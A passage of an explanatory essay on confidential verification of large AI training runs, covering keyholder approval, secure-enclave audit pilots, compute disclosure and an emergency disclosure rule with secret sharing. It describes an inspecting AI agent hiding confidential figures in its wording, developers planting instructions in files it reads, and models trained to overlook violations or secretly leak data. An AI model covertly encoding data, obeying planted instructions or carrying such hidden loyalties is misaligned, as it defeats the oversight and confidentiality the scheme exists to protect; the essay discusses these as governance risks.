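The agent's answer would have to be very short. An agent that wrote a 500-word explanation could easily hide the chip count, the start date and the total in its choice of words, since a number up to a million fits in 20 bits. If it could only choose among "approve", "refuse", "ask for more tests" and "uncertain", it could pass on no more than two bits. But keyholders would then have no reasons to examine, and would depend entirely on the agent's judgement.

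The developer could try to deceive the agent by planting instructions in the files it reads. Choosing the model is also hard, because the most capable models come from the companies the agent would inspect. A developer that supplied the model could train it to overlook the developer's violations, and keyholders who supplied it could train it to secretly leak confidential information. How to use AI to analyse confidential data and share only aggregate results was still a question for future research at *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May.

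Organisations have, however, tested the procedure for agreeing on what an inspector may do. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Each side put its confidential material on its own server, along with a made-up version that the other side could see. A researcher wrote a test using the made-up versions. Both sides then read and signed the code, and a protected H100 ran it on the real material and sent the result only to the people entitled to it.

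GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for a secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset served as the confidential test. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes, of which just over one was computation. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a frontier developer would want to hide.

A later pilot audit used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the participants couldn't inspect the whole system because some of Google's proprietary code had to stay in it. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, since the protection slowed the computation by less than 5%. Keyholders from rival countries would probably take longer to agree on a test than organisations that had volunteered to work together.

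### Dividing the file among keyholders

Each keyholder could also receive a different part of the file, such as the security plan, the test results or the purpose of the model, so that no single leak would expose everything. But if five keyholders each see one part and the licence needs three signatures, a keyholder who finds a fatal flaw can't stop the run, because the other four don't know about it and can still sign.

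If the file is split among five keyholders and a licence needs three signatures, blocking the licence takes three refusals. Each part therefore has to go to three keyholders, and each keyholder sees an average of 60% of the file. If all five must sign, each part can go to just one keyholder, but then any keyholder can veto the run for any reason. Alternatively, a keyholder who finds a flaw could warn the others without showing them the evidence, but they would have to decide whether to believe the warning. All of the keyholders could still miss a danger that is visible only when two parts are read together.

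### The case for publishing training compute

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) and two colleagues at the data publication Our World in Data argue that AI companies should have to publish how much compute they use to train their models, because this would help people forecast AI progress. AI has improved partly because companies use more compute and partly because researchers have found better methods. If most of the progress comes from compute, shortages of chips and electricity could slow it down, but if most of it comes from better methods, it could continue quickly and leave governments little time to react.

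Outsiders can't tell the two apart without the figures. Most of the numbers they have are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If training compute grew fourfold a year, an error that large would equal about two and a half years of growth. Researchers have no estimate for half of the models, including almost every leading model of the past year, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. She writes that companies already know the numbers and could publish them the same day.

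Secrecy may also hide a concentration of power. If one developer used ten times as much compute as anyone else, keyholders might know while voters and legislators did not. Cotra would go much further than publishing a total. She discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project to let everyone see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results. This would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies rely on. Cotra concedes that it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China, and she expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

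Publishing total compute is a far smaller step, and it is compatible with most of the secrecy in an approval scheme. A developer could publish the figure when it releases the model, by which time the run's end date is much less useful to rivals. It could also hide the exact total by publishing a range. A range from $1 \times 10^{26}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP leaves an uncertainty of about half a year if compute grows fourfold a year, which is precise enough for forecasting. Companies would have to agree on how to count repeated operations and different number formats. Publishing at release would also leave out models that a company keeps for its own use, which may matter most to anyone worried about a concentration of power.

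### Developers' and states' reasons for secrecy

Some of the developers' reasons for confidentiality also concern safety. If a company publishes how it trains its models, competitors can catch up faster, and the race becomes harder to slow. This applies more to methods than to total compute, though Anthropic treats both as commercially sensitive.

States can also refuse to join. An article in War on the Rocks uses the nuclear test ban as an example. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the only ones that needed intrusive checks, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. Keyholders who demand too much information could similarly end up with an agreement that exempts military training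 runs. An article in Lawfare argues for cryptography because it would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) looks for arrangements that the US and China could both accept. It discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that can be checked, and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

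A compute limit is already specific enough to check, unlike a claim that a training run is safe. Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for verification is premature, because companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. The United States and China could therefore agree on a confidential check of the compute threshold well before they agree on what would justify approving a run above it.

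### A suspected seizure of power

Suppose the example developer truthfully reports, with a valid proof, that it has done no unlicensed run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. An engineer then tells one of the five keyholders that the company's chief executive and a few officials are secretly retraining an approved model to obey them, and plan to supply it to the army and police. The retraining takes $10^{23}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, and the cluster can finish it in less than an hour and a half. The original licence covers versions derived from the model, so the developer doesn't need a new licence.

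The full usage record would help little, because such a short job looks like many others. If the plan also required thousands of copies of the model, the record or audited reports of how the company divides its compute might show chips moving from customers to internal work, but neither would show what the copies were for. Petrie and colleagues point out that chips can't detect intent. A chip does the same calculations to find weaknesses in software whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them.

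An emergency disclosure rule would therefore have to cover the training data, the code, the instructions given to the model and the names of the people who ordered the work. It could work as follows:

1. A keyholder submits a signed statement of the suspicion and the evidence. An employee's testimony counts, and the law protects the employee. (The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists protection for whistleblowers among the ways to verify developers' claims.)
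2. Four of the five keyholders have to agree that the evidence meets a standard they set in advance.
3. The developer opens the relevant records to several cleared reviewers in a controlled room, but not to the keyholders.
4. Within 14 days, the reviewers report whether they found evidence of the plan. The keyholders publish the fact that the disclosure took place, and the reviewers' access ends.

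The developer might delete the records first. To guard against this, it could regularly deposit an encrypted copy with an outside archive and divide the decryption key among the keyholders, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. On the line $y = 7 + 3x$, the key is 7, and the keyholders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Determining a cubic curve takes four points, which fits the rule of four out of five. The archive would be a target, though, and four keyholders who obtained the copy could read it without telling anyone.

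Most emergency disclosures would probably involve innocent developers. Suppose one developer in 1,000 is preparing to seize power in a given year, and the evidence meets the keyholders' standard for 90% of those developers and 2% of the rest. Only about one disclosure in 23 would then uncover a real plan. A hostile keyholder could also collect weak allegations until one succeeded, just to let outsiders see a competitor's code. A penalty for false statements would discourage this, but it might also silence an engineer who was honestly unsure.

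The people planning the seizure could also misuse the rule. A government that wanted to stay in power illegally could accuse a developer that had refused to help it, or demand the evidence in order to identify the engineer. Petrie and colleagues argue that requiring several major states to approve the rules makes it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political aims. Requiring four votes has that effect here, but it also lets any two keyholders block an inquiry, including two allied governments that support the plan. If three votes were enough, it would take three keyholders to block an inquiry, but three hostile keyholders could open any developer's records. No voting threshold helps if most keyholders are involved in the plan, so the scheme's secrecy rules should leave employees free to take their evidence to a court, a legislature or the press.
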